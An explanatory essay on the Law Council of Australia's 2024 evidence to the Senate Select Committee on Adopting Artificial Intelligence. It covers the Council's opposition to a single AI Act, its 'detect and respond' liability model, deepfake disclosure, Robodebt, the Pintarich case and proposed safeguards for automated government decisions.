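# The Law Council of Australia's evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence

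## What was the Senate inquiry, and how did the Law Council take part?

The Law Council of Australia is the legal profession's national representative body. In 2024 it gave written and then oral evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a group of senators asked by the upper house of Australia's parliament to examine the spread of AI. The Law Council argued for stronger regulation, beginning with high-risk uses. It opposed a single comprehensive "AI Act" and preferred to extend existing laws, adding targeted new ones where those fell short. It also wanted binding rules to keep automated decisions, including the government's, open to scrutiny and review. In November 2024 the committee recommended the kind of economy-wide law that the Law Council had opposed, but agreed with much of what the Law Council had sought on automated decisions.

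### The committee and its task

The Senate creates a select committee by resolution to look into one subject, and the committee normally dissolves once it has reported. Until then, it can call for submissions, question witnesses in public and publish the evidence it receives. It cannot legislate, but it makes recommendations to the government, which may accept them, reject them or delay its response. In this case the response, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), took more than a year.

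On 26 March 2024, the Senate passed a resolution that gave the committee seven terms of reference, the subjects it had to cover. *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the committee's final report, reprints them. The Law Council addressed five of the seven.

| Term | Subject | What the Law Council covered in writing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Recent trends and opportunities, especially in generative AI | Generative AI; machine learning |
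| (b) | Risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error | High-risk uses; algorithmic bias; transparency; the Robodebt scheme of false welfare debts; AI legal services |
| (c) | Emerging international approaches to AI risk | The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States |
| (d) | Ways to adopt AI that benefit citizens, the environment or growth | No answer |
| (e) | Fostering a responsible AI industry in Australia | One short section |
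| (f) | Threats to democracy and trust in institutions from generative AI | General comments; transparency and accountability, including in government decisions |
| (g) | Environmental impacts | No answer |

The committee had six members by the time the Law Council appeared. Tony Sheldon of the Labor Party was chair, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin, also of Labor, had replaced Fatima Payman on the committee on 4 July. The other members were David Pocock, an independent, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the opposition Coalition. Varun Ghosh of Labor also took part, but not as a full member. The member list in the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the complete final report, wrongly gives Reynolds's party as Labor; she and McGrath wrote their *Dissenting report* as the committee's Coalition members.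 Labor, then in government, held two of the six seats, so it could not carry a report on its own votes.

The committee received 245 submissions and held six public hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. The Senate first set a reporting deadline of 19 September, but on 17 September extended it to 26 November so that senators could see how generative AI affected the American election of 5 November. They concluded that it had little effect. The committee released an interim report on AI and elections in October. Cyber Daily, in *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024), reported the tabling of the 222-page final report on 27 November, with a dissent from the two Coalition senators and additional comments from the Greens and Pocock.

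The government began its own consultation on AI regulation in June 2023. In September 2024 it published a paper with three options for legislation. The Law Council had finished giving evidence to the senators by then, so it could not have addressed those options specifically.

None of the seven terms mentions automated decision-making (ADM), although the Law Council discusses it throughout its evidence. ADM is the use of a computer system, with or without AI, to make a decision about a person or to help make it. The committee's definition includes systems used before the final decision to make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome to a human decision-maker, guide that person through the relevant facts, law or policy, or automate part of the fact-finding. The Australian Senate's *Automated decision-making*, the fifth chapter of the final report, uses the Commonwealth Ombudsman's examples,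 which range from a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation to a machine-learning tool that makes predictions.

The committee treated automated decision-making (ADM) as within its terms of reference whether or not a system used AI. A definition limited to AI would have excluded Robodebt, the case that did most to shape the Australian debate. Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully used automated income calculations, which required only simple arithmetic, to raise false debts against welfare recipients.

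### How the Law Council speaks

The Law Council dates from 1933. Its members are 16 state and territory law societies and bar associations, together with Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms. Through these 17 "constituent bodies" it represents more than 104,000 lawyers. Each body appoints one director to a board of 23, and the other six directors are elected executive members. The board meets quarterly to set policy, and the executive is responsible for that policy between meetings. The executive is led by a president, who normally serves for one year. Greg McIntyre SC was president in 2024.

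Much of the Law Council of Australia's drafting begins in its constituent bodies and specialist committees. Its submission to the senators, *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), acknowledges three of its 17 constituent bodies, all from the two most populous states: the Law Society of New South Wales, the Law Institute of Victoria and the Victorian Bar. It also acknowledges members of the Media and Communications Committee, which belongs to the Law Council's Business Law Section. The other 14 constituent bodies may well have agreed with the whole submission, but it doesn't show what they contributed.

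One of the three contributions is public. The Law Society of New South Wales' *Opportunities and impacts arising out of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024) is a letter of 8 May 2024 to Dr James Popple, the Law Council's chief executive. The Society's committees on privacy and data law and on public law contributed to it. The Law Council's submission, made twelve days later, repeated a good deal of its member's letter almost unaltered.

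Paragraph 7 of the Law Council's submission, for example, repeats the Society's sentence calling for coordination in any Australian framework, even one with "no single regulatory function tasked to govern AI". The submission also keeps the Society's "we". The Law Council first refers to itself as "the Law Council", switches to "we" in paragraphs 5 and 7, where it uses the Society's text, and returns to the third person in paragraph 9.

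A passage on risk passed from the Society to the Law Council and then into the committee's report. The Society divided the risks of AI into technical risks, risks to human rights and society, and "existential" risks, by which it meant worries about what it is to be human, not about extinction. Its description of the last group was a marked quotation from a 2023 submission by computer scientists and ethicists at the University of Melbourne. The Law Council kept the sentence and a footnote to Melbourne, but left quotation marks around only the words "existential risks". The committee then quoted the whole passage near the start of its report's second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. It omitted the footnote, as it did with all quoted material, so Melbourne's wording appears in the report as the Law Council's.

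When the Law Council edited the Society's text, it tended to soften the wording. The Society had written that, without a federal human rights framework, there "needs to be" a principled approach to bias and intrusions on privacy, and that thinking in terms of harm minimisation "is" one way to get there. In the Law Council's version, as the Australian Senate quotes it, there "should be" such an approach and harm minimisation "may be" one way. The Society's letter also quotes the Law Council's 2023 call for an "optimal and bespoke approach" to regulation, a phrase the Law Council repeated in 2024.

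This is a normal way for a federation of professional bodies to work, and the Law Council made the words its own by adopting them. But where the Society wrote a paragraph for the Law Council, their agreement on that point does not represent two independent judgments.

### The written submission

The Law Council's submission, number 152, is dated 20 May 2024, the day of the committee's first hearing, and has 82 numbered paragraphs. It skips terms of reference (d) and (g), the two furthest from legal practice, though it covers some of (d) under (a). There the Law Council says AI could cut costs, make decisions more consistent and improve healthcare. But it found it difficult to give a firm view of future benefits because AI was changing quickly and there was little technical information about particular systems.

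The Law Council attached a much longer document to its 82-paragraph submission. This document, Appendix A, was its submission of 17 August 2023 to the industry department's consultation on "safe and responsible AI". In paragraph 9 of the new submission, the Law Council summarises the earlier one in five points, including its preference for targeted laws over an AI Act and its call for reform of automated decision-making, and refers the senators to the appendix for the detail.

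This saved repetition, but the fuller argument was nine months old when it reached the committee. In January 2024 the government had published its interim response to that same consultation. In March the European Parliament had adopted the EU's AI Act, the best-known example of the single statute that the Law Council did not want for Australia. The new submission updates the account of overseas developments under term (c), but the detailed case for the Law Council's preferred model predates both events.

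The committee drew on the Law Council's submission for an account of "hallucinations" (false statements that a generative system produces), a list of uses that the EU bans, and part of its definition of generative AI. The Law Council had taken that part of the definition from a 2023 report by Genevieve Bell and colleagues for the National Science and Technology Council. Bell tabled the report at the committee's first hearing.

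### The hearing of 16 July 2024

The Law Council appeared at the committee's third hearing, at Parliament House in Canberra. Human Rights Watch, Digital Rights Watch, the Human Rights Law Centre, the software company Adobe and several academics also gave evidence. A preview by the news agency AAP, published in InDaily SA as *Call for extra tax on companies replacing workers with AI* (2024), focused mostly on performers and media workers who wanted payment for work used in training AI, and mentioned the Law Council only in its last line.

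Five people represented the Law Council:

- Dr Fabian Horton, chair of its Futures Committee
- Angus Lang SC, assistant national chair of its Intellectual Property Committee
- Professor Peter Leonard, a member of the Media and Communications Committee
- Olga Ganopolsky, chair of the Business Law Section's Privacy Law Committee
- John Farrell, an executive policy lawyer on the staff, to whose address the New South Wales society had emailed its letter

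The list covered privacy, copyright and technology well. Nobody on it held a position in administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions and how courts and tribunals review them, although reform of automated decision-making in government was one of the Law Council's main requests.

Horton tabled a written opening statement, placing a copy on the committee's record. The Australian Senate's *Submissions and additional information*, an appendix to the final report, lists it among seven tabled documents. Leonard's evidence stands out in the body of the report. The chapter on automated decision-making gives his views on two matters, without the senators' questions.

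The first was what a standard for AI-driven decisions might require. Leonard suggested, as an example, that an automated system should have to be demonstrably at least as reliable as humans at the decisions people will rely on it to make. He added that the "humans in the loop", who check or approve the system's output, should have the skills to judge how reliable the system is and should understand its limits.

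The second condition is the stronger of the two. Many witnesses wanted a human involved in important decisions, but an official who cannot tell a good output from a bad one provides little real check. The reliability test is hard to apply because an agency would need to know how often its own staff get such decisions wrong. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the same inquiry that AI can replicate human error, often at large scale. Officials make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or come to light quickly, whereas a faulty program repeats the same mistake for everyone who fits the pattern. A system could therefore match human accuracy on average and still do more concentrated harm, so Leonard's test looks better as a minimum than as a sufficient condition.

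His other point concerned liability. The Law Council had argued that consumer and product law should require AI products to be fit for their purpose, safe and reliable. Although his side wanted to rely on existing law, Leonard acknowledged that it was difficult to apply to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. Such a model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that its developer should have anticipated a particular use and its risks. Professor Keith McNeil, a witness in a private capacity, described a similar problem in medicine. A regulator can assess an algorithm that a company designs for medicine, but doctors may also use ChatGPT "off label", for work that it was never designed to do. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society said that the statutory guarantees in consumer law would probably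 bind the company that sells an app, but probably not the developer of the underlying model.

The committee attributed two further remarks to the Law Council without naming a speaker, and their conversational phrasing suggests that they also come from the hearing. One was that the duty to practise law falls on humans, who must exercise their own discretion and give reliable advice whether or not AI has assisted them. The other was that administrative law lacks principles to make agencies think carefully about when they should use an algorithm in a decision at all, and that agencies need far more capacity to evaluate how much they already rely on automated systems.

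Senators who want more than a witness can provide at a hearing may put a question "on notice" and receive a written answer later. The Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* page lists 59 such answers, none of them from the Law Council. Two other witnesses from 16 July, Adobe and the Human Rights Law Centre, did send answers. In response to questions from Sheldon and Darmanin about AI in public decision-making and AI regulation, the Centre recommended a model similar to the EU's AI Act. The committee therefore received a further written argument for comprehensive legislation after that day's hearing, but nothing further from the Law Council against it.

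## Why did the Law Council oppose a single AI Act, and what did it propose instead?

The Law Council thought AI needed binding rules because voluntary codes were too weak, but it wanted parliament to spread those rules across many laws instead of writing one AI Act. Nearly all of its reasoning is in the 2023 submission, which is the appendix to its evidence.

### The argument against an AI Act

In 2023 Australia governed AI through voluntary ethical principles and general laws, such as those on consumer protection, privacy and crime. The Law Council of Australia saw the appeal of voluntary codes, or "soft law", while nobody knew how the technology would develop. But a code protects people only if firms adopt and follow it. The Law Council wanted binding law where conduct could cause significant harm and firms had too little incentive to prevent it.

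It was nearly as wary of legislating too early. In a fast-moving industry, lawmakers may struggle to tell harmful conduct from harmless or useful conduct, and rules aimed at today's products may soon be out of date. An AI Act, it said, would need "significant revision" in the short to medium term for three reasons:

- AI systems were changing quickly, perhaps exponentially.
- AI was turning up inside products of every kind.
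- People's views of which uses were acceptable would shift.

The Law Council also pointed out that countries had not agreed on a regulatory model. Because AI raised such a range of issues, it doubted that a uniform approach would emerge for Australia to copy.

The point about revision is weaker than it looks, because a targeted statute on facial recognition would age too, and a parliament that spreads its AI rules over a dozen Acts has to keep them all current. Parliament can also settle the principles in an AI Act and leave the lists to regulations, which are quicker to change. In a 2024 letter to the Law Council, *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the Law Society of New South Wales suggested this method for banning particular AI practices.

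A better reason to oppose a single Act is that AI is spreading into ordinary products. Australia already regulates medical products, cars and financial services, and an AI Act could add a second set of duties for the same product. The EU dealt with this partly by classing AI as high-risk when it is a component of certain listed products, and the Law Council called the resulting test "fairly complex".

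In May 2024 it was still fair to say that no model had settled. The European Parliament had adopted its AI Act, but Britain was relying on existing regulators and voluntary measures, and the United States on an executive order. The lack of a settled model is a reason to be careful about copying one, but it doesn't show that a single statute would fail in Australia. The Law Council said that any framework should fit Australia's existing regulation, economy and legal culture, but it didn't name any feature of Australian law that an AI Act would disrupt. It came closest in a passage on privacy, which said that European courts read data protection law in the light of human rights and that Australia has no federal bill of rights to support that reading, but it didn't extend the point to the AI Act.

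### What the Law Council would have done instead

Instead of a single AI Act, the Law Council proposed a "multi-faceted" approach. The government would first look for gaps in existing laws, then amend those laws, and write new statutes for particular industries or uses where amendment was not enough. It would also ban uses with unacceptable risks, set mandatory standards, and publish guidance for businesses already using AI.

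The Law Council objected to the single statute more than to the rules inside it, and its own proposal borrowed a good deal from the EU. It supported risk-based regulation, in which duties grow with the harm that a use could cause, and wanted Australia to draw on the EU's work on levels of risk. The EU's Act has four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Law Council singled out practices on the EU's draft list of bans, including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring, and said that Australian law did not protect people adequately against all of them.

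The Law Council proposed a dedicated taskforce to advise the government on which further reforms to make and how urgently. For 18 months the taskforce would watch how binding law worked in places such as the EU and China, and how guidelines worked in places such as Singapore and the United States. It would also review federal and state laws and consult widely before giving its advice. The Law Council wanted the government to act sooner where a problem and a legal gap were already evident, and warned that Australia would lose influence over international rules if it watched for too long.

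If ministers had set up the taskforce in August 2023, its advice would have been due in early 2025. Instead, in February 2024 they announced a temporary expert group with a term ending on 30 June, and the Law Council asked for something longer-lasting. By then the Law Council was calling its proposed taskforce "independent", whereas in 2023 it had called it "interdepartmental", which would ordinarily mean a body made up of officials.

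The Law Council wanted any law that followed to meet two principles. One was technology neutrality, which means the law should regulate what someone does, whatever tool they use. The Law Council gave the example of a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person or event. Whether a deepfake is wrongful depends on its purpose and use, so laws on fraud or defamation should apply to it as they would to any other fake. A technology-neutral law lasts longer because it doesn't depend on a description of the technology.

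The Law Council did not apply technological neutrality strictly. In 2023 it wrote that how a decision is made should be "irrelevant" to how that decision is regulated. In 2024 it wanted regulation to focus on the characteristics of AI that call for a response, such as autonomy and the ability to adapt, which is close to the opposite. Several of its own proposals apply only to AI. Neutrality makes sense in its proposals as a default, with exceptions for problems caused by characteristics of AI itself.

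The other principle was that rules should not single out "large" or "major" providers. A small provider can grow very fast, as ChatGPT had shown, and harm can be serious even if it affects only one person. Small firms may also lack the money or incentive to adopt safeguards that large firms use voluntarily. Any size threshold might be arbitrary, and rules for large firms alone could push customers towards riskier products from smaller firms.

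These are good reasons not to exempt small firms from rules about dangerous uses. But applying the same rules to every firm isn't neutral between competitors, as the Law Council explained elsewhere in the same document. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large firm can spread over more sales, so a heavy burden may favour incumbents. The Law Council proposed proportionate rules, with guidance and practical tools for smaller businesses.

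### A duty to disclose AI-generated content

The Law Council was most willing to legislate in advance on fakes. It wanted the government to commit immediately to a "basic transparency obligation" on those who create and use AI systems, then consult on the details. Content made with AI would carry a hard-to-remove disclosure saying so and, where possible, naming the system. In some contexts the people responsible for making and spreading the content would also have to identify themselves.

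Existing laws punish deception only after the event, and only if someone notices it and finds the culprit. The Law Council thought neither was likely enough when the deception used AI. It gave the hypothetical example of a fake voicemail in a relative's voice asking for money or keys. It also worried that jurors who know how good fakes have become might doubt genuine video evidence.

The Law Council offered Article 52 of the EU's draft AI Act as a model. The article required providers to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious, and required users to label deepfakes. The draft made exceptions for law enforcement and for freedom of expression and the arts.

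A scammer will not label a fake voicemail, so a duty on users to label AI-generated content would mostly affect honest people. A duty on the companies that build the systems is more promising, because a mark added when the content is created doesn't depend on the user's goodwill. Even then, some criminals will use tools that add no mark, and listeners may come to trust unmarked recordings too readily. The Law Council did not present the duty as a complete answer, and also wanted technical ways to detect fakes, public education and obligations to take fakes down.

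### "Detect and respond"

For most other risks, the Law Council preferred to let firms proceed and hold them responsible for the results. It took this "detect and respond" approach partly from cyber security, where organisations assume that some attacks will succeed and prepare to catch them quickly. Each firm would assess the harms its system might cause, and might have to disclose that it had made the assessment, though not necessarily its contents.

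In paragraph 56 of the 2023 submission, the Law Council set four conditions under which a ban or restriction in advance may be unnecessary:

- Someone is likely to detect a significant harm to people or the environment promptly.
- Money is an appropriate remedy for the loss.
- Penalties are substantial.
- Recovery of damages or penalties is likely enough to give firms a reason to reduce the risk.

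The conditions must all hold at once. Suppose an AI tool will cause $1 million of harm and a $300,000 repair would prevent it. A firm that is certain to pay for the harm will make the repair. But if there is only an even chance that anyone detects the harm, and then only an even chance that the victims recover their loss, the firm expects to pay $250,000, which is less than the repair costs. Damages and penalties together would have to exceed $1.2 million to restore the incentive to repair.

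Many of the harms that troubled the Law Council fail at least one of these conditions. A hiring program that marks down women's applications is unlikely to be detected promptly, because rejected applicants rarely learn how it ranked them. The Law Council noted that consumers cannot see the incorrect decisions AI makes about them. Deepfakes are also hard to detect promptly, and their makers may be untraceable. Money is a poor remedy for Robert Williams, the Detroit man in the 2024 submission who spent hours in custody after a facial recognition error. People may also be unable to recover damages from a small firm with no assets, or from a foreign developer when several contracts separate its general-purpose model from the person it harmed.

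That makes it hard to accept the Law Council's view that advance restrictions are not justified "in most cases". This may be true of most uses of AI, since so many are trivial, but it is much less likely to be true of the high-risk uses that the Law Council wanted Australia to regulate first.

The detect-and-respond model is also hard to reconcile with the "precautionary" approach that the Law Council sought in the same document. Precaution ordinarily means acting against a serious risk before the evidence of harm is complete, whereas detect and respond waits for the harm. The Law Council also made precaution conditional on evidence that existing laws were insufficient. One can reconcile the two approaches by reading that condition as requiring proof of a gap in the law rather than proof of an injury. Harms that fail the four conditions would then be covered by rules made in advance, and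 the rest by liability afterwards.

The scheme is sensible, but the Law Council left readers to piece it together. It also raised the possibility of formal testing before release, as in the car industry, which is nearly the opposite of detect and respond. Four constituent bodies and six committees contributed to the 2023 submission, and the mixture of approaches may reflect disagreement among them. The Law Council recommended detect and respond again in the main text of its 2024 submission but left out the four conditions, so senators had to turn to the appendix to learn how demanding they were.

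Not all regulators shared the Law Council's preference. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC, the corporate and financial regulator, accepted that fast-moving technology is hard to regulate but still supported imposing mandatory measures on high-risk uses in advance.

### A gap in the law: the car insurance contract

The Law Council gave one example of a gap in existing law. A driver applies for car insurance on a website. The insurer uses a "smart contract", software that forms an agreement and carries it out automatically. The program is supposed to offer cover to reliable drivers. It searches the internet, finds that the applicant has an impressive career, and classes them as reliable without considering their driving history, whereas a human agent would have refused cover.

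The Law Council, citing a 2022 article by Mark Giancaspro, thought it unclear whether the insurer could escape the policy by pleading mistake. Contract law sometimes releases parties who misunderstood what they were agreeing to. But here the insurer wrote a program to make decisions, the program made one, and neither party misunderstood the effect of the agreement. An irrational decision that the insurer didn't want may not count as a "mistake" in the legal sense.

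The Law Council found this result absurd, but that is debatable. The insurer chose the software, saved money by using it, and could have tested it, so a court might reasonably leave the loss with the insurer rather than with a customer who answered every question honestly. Still, it is uncertain who bears the risk, and the government could remove that uncertainty by stating who does.

The same passage describes a second, clearer gap. The Australian Consumer Law, the national consumer statute, expressly counts computer software as "goods", but state and territory laws on the sale of goods do not. In New South Wales, courts have treated a program supplied on a physical device as goods, but there is legal authority that the same kind of program is not goods when the buyer downloads it. A buyer's rights under state law could therefore depend on how the software is delivered, and most AI software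 is downloaded or accessed through a website.

Both examples support the Law Council's method, though neither is an argument against having an AI Act as well. An Act that required developers to test their systems and keep records would not settle whether a contract is binding or whether a download counts as goods, so someone would still have to amend or clarify the older law.

The Law Council was cautious about how many such gaps exist. Its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a submission to the Treasury in November 2024, found no clear evidence that the consumer statute was inadequate for AI, either as it stood or with amendments. It also warned that firms might exploit gaps left by reforms aimed specifically at AI products, which is a risk of the Law Council's own approach.

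### The case for an AI Act

One argument for a single Act is that existing laws may not cover the companies that build AI systems. Those laws mostly govern particular relationships, such as seller and consumer or employer and worker, and the developer of a general-purpose model may have no such relationship with the person its model harms. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), its paper on mandatory "guardrails", the Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that Australia had few rules aimed at the development of AI, unlike gene or nuclear technology. It concluded from its consultations that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

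A single Act would also provide rules for uses of AI nobody has thought of yet. If lawmakers instead look for gaps in existing law, a new use may go without suitable rules until someone shows that the existing ones fail. For this reason ACCAN, which represents consumers of communications services, wanted a mandatory economy-wide approach as a "default baseline" for government and business. ACCAN made this argument to the department, but the Human Rights Law Centre had urged the senators to support an EU-style law.

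The Law Council answered that overlapping laws would bring duplication and uncertainty, which is a fair warning for industries that already have a specialist regulator. On developers, it said that everyone in the supply chain, from the original developer to the final supplier, should be accountable, and it thought the consumer statute's wide definition of "manufacturer" could cover developers. This second answer is weaker, because an accountability principle needs a statute to enforce it, and the Law Council's own witness, Peter Leonard, conceded at the July hearing that consumer law is hard to apply to general-purpose models.

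### The three options of September 2024

The government's paper proposed ten guardrails for high-risk AI, nine of which were identical to those in an existing voluntary standard. The guardrails included risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge outcomes. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) would both have duties, most of which would apply before any harm occurred. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three ways to make the guardrails binding, and the Law Society of New South Wales set out the merits of each for the Law Council.

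| Option | What parliament would do | Advantage, according to the Law Society | Drawback, according to the Law Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Add the guardrails to existing laws | Less risk of inconsistency or duplication | Slow, because of the number of laws to review and amend |
| 2. Framework | Pass framework legislation and amend existing laws to go with it | Adapts existing laws and expands the powers of existing regulators | Unlikely to cover AI developers, or areas outside existing laws |
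| 3. Whole-of-economy | Pass a new AI Act | Closer to the EU, and to Britain's plans | Overlap with existing laws; may need frequent amendment |

The society also observed that the guardrails would apply only in high-risk settings, so even an AI Act would cover a limited set of uses. This somewhat weakens the Law Council's objection that AI is too varied for one statute. Others who responded to the paper wanted Option 3, which the committee later chose too. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended it outright, and the think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for an AI Commissioner under a new Act.

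The Law Council responded to the paper on 9 October 2024, in a submission to the industry department rather than the committee. It preferred Option 2, as it told the Treasury the following month. It still opposed a comprehensive Act, but qualified this as its position "at this early stage" in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), its summary of the submission. It saw merit in confining AI-specific laws to high-risk uses and general-purpose AI until a fuller review was possible.

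The Law Council's position had nevertheless shifted somewhat since 2023, when it wanted to amend existing laws and add narrow statutes where they fell short. It now accepted framework legislation and thought that mandatory guardrails across the whole supply chain could be effective. It also put more emphasis on preventing harm than on responding to it. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the web page that accompanies the submission, endorsed the paper's "emphasis on preventative measures". When the Law Council listed the elements of its "multi-faceted" approach for the Treasury in November, it left out its preference for existing and targeted laws over an AI Act.

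Option 2 did not settle how to regulate developers. Framework legislation that takes effect only through existing laws may not reach companies those laws don't already cover, as the Law Society had warned, and the guardrails would not extend across the supply chain. But if the legislation imposes duties on developers directly, it is hard to distinguish from a short AI Act.

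## What protections did it seek for people affected by AI and automated decisions?

The Law Council mostly wanted to let companies proceed with AI and hold them responsible for any harm. It was stricter with government, and wanted rules in place before an agency used a computer to make any decision about a person.

Officials have legal duties that mostly don't apply to companies. They need legal authority to act, and when they have discretion they must consider the individual case. They often have to give reasons, and a tribunal or court can usually review their decisions. The Law Council of Australia summed up the underlying principles as lawfulness, fairness, rationality and transparency.

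Automation makes all of these duties harder to meet. An Act normally gives a power to an office-holder, so a program may lack authority to exercise it unless the Act allows for automation, as more and more Commonwealth Acts do. A program also treats people with similar data the same way, whereas the law expects an official to engage in "an active intellectual process". With machine learning, where a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person, even the agency may be unable to trace how the program reached its answer. People who don't know why a decision went against them, or that a computer was involved, can hardly judge whether to appeal.

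The Law Council wanted agencies to explain what data they had trained an AI system on, how it turned inputs into outputs, and what they had done about bias, rather than just disclose that they had used AI.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the Law Council's main example of automation that breached these principles. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The scheme averaged these figures and compared them with the wages people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *Automated decision-making: Balancing efficiency and legality post-Robodebt*.

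Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on welfare. The tax office has a record of $26,000. The program averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each, and so treats the person as having $13,000 of undeclared income while on welfare. It then calculates a debt, although the person owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many welfare recipients move in and out of work.

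Robodebt ran from 2016 to 2019. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the government claimed $1.7 billion from 453,000 people and at the peak sent 20,000 notices a week, without explaining how it had calculated the debts. The same page cites the royal commission's finding that the scheme's net cost to the Commonwealth was $565 million, after refunds and other expenses.

The Law Council told the senators that Robodebt was not an AI system, though in the attached 2023 submission it had blamed the scheme for a loss of public trust "in the use of AI". The royal commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid", because its coded rules stayed the same until a person changed them. Anyone could have followed the arithmetic if officials had disclosed it. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for regulating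 automated decisions, but it provides little evidence about the special difficulty of explaining machine learning.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automation. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the Commonwealth to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the Commonwealth to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

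The Law Council described both recommendations as somewhat stronger than they were. It told the senators that the framework in 17.1 would settle when automation was inappropriate, for example where decisions would affect vulnerable people, but the recommendation doesn't include this. In 2023 it also quoted 17.2 as proposing a "central regulator", but the wording in the commission's published list is "a body". The Australian Government accepted or accepted in principle all of the commission's recommendations in November 2023. Since these two were only to "consider" reform, accepting them did not commit it to legislate.

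### When is a computer's output a decision?

The Law Council's other main example was a tax case. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest, and in November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

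In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one against Pintarich. All three judges read the letter as accepting the lump sum in full settlement, but the majority held that a decision to waive interest needed "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation". The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not communicate a decision. The High Court refused to hear an appeal. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) complained that asking whether a decision existed was "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system.

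A fully automated system has no mental process, so if the majority's test applied, its output might not be a "decision". A person might then be unable to use laws that provide for review of decisions or reasons for them. An agency could also disown an output that favoured the person, as the tax office did. Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. He pointed out that departments already relied on computers for bulk decisions, and that under the Business Names Registration Act a computer's decision counts as the agency's own.

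The case leaves the law in doubt, but it does not establish that an automated output can never be a decision. A human was handling Pintarich's file, and the majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every issue. They also found little help in cases about which decisions are reviewable under the main judicial review statute. The Law Council of Australia overlooked this in a later submission to the privacy regulator, *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), when it described the ruling as a definition of a reviewable decision under that statute. It also noted there that courts have other powers of review, and that the statute covers some conduct and failures to decide.

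In 2023 the Law Council responded to *Pintarich* by calling for "proper scrutiny by humans" to ensure that automated conclusions amounted to decisions. This scrutiny would take up much of the time that automation saves. The Law Council also quoted a simpler proposal by the Australian Human Rights Commission for the law on reasons to state that "decision" includes one made by automation. Scrutiny might have stopped Pintarich's letter before it went out. Neither change would clearly have made the letter binding, because the tax office used the template to write to him and not to decide about interest, but Justice Kerr's test would have protected him.

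### The safeguards

The Law Council first proposed most of its safeguards in June 2022, in *Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation*, a submission to a government taskforce. In 2023 it repeated them and added proposals for random audits and an oversight body. It asked for both additions again in the main text of its evidence to the senators.

| Stage | Safeguard | What the Law Council wanted |
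|---|---|---|
| Now | Audit | The government commissions an audit of every current or proposed use of AI and automation in administrative decisions |
| Legislation | Express authority | Any Act that lets a computer exercise a power states this, in standard wording |
| Before use | Suitability assessment | The agency assesses whether the system is suitable for that power |
| During use | Governance | A team from several disciplines keeps the system lawful and up to date |
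| During use | Publication | Officials publish the arrangement and the assessment, in enough detail for people to understand broadly how the system works |
| During use | Random audits | Humans regularly check for errors and bias |
| Each decision | Notice | The agency tells people when automation played a significant part |
| Each decision | Reasons | People can request reasons that a human can explain, backed by a full audit trail |
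| Each decision | Review | People can seek review, preferably by a human in the agency, and the agency tells them how |
| Across government | Central regulator | One body oversees the design and use of automated systems and evaluates them regularly |

Express authority to use computers would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because the income averaging was unlawful whether a clerk or a computer did it. The suitability assessment would have done more to prevent it, because someone would have had to ask whether averaged income could prove a debt. The Law Council noted that the government extended the scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating a pilot that had already shown problems.

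The requirement for reasons is the most demanding. Read literally, it rules out any system whose workings a human can't explain, including much of machine learning. In 2023 the Law Council also wanted manufacturers and organisations to have a duty to avoid algorithms that nobody could test. In 2024 it was more accommodating, accepting that AI might be unable to "justify" its decisions and suggesting mandatory risk assessments, human review and random audits. These measures are useful, but a reviewer who can't find out why the program refused a claim has to decide the claim again from the beginning, which is slow if many people appeal.

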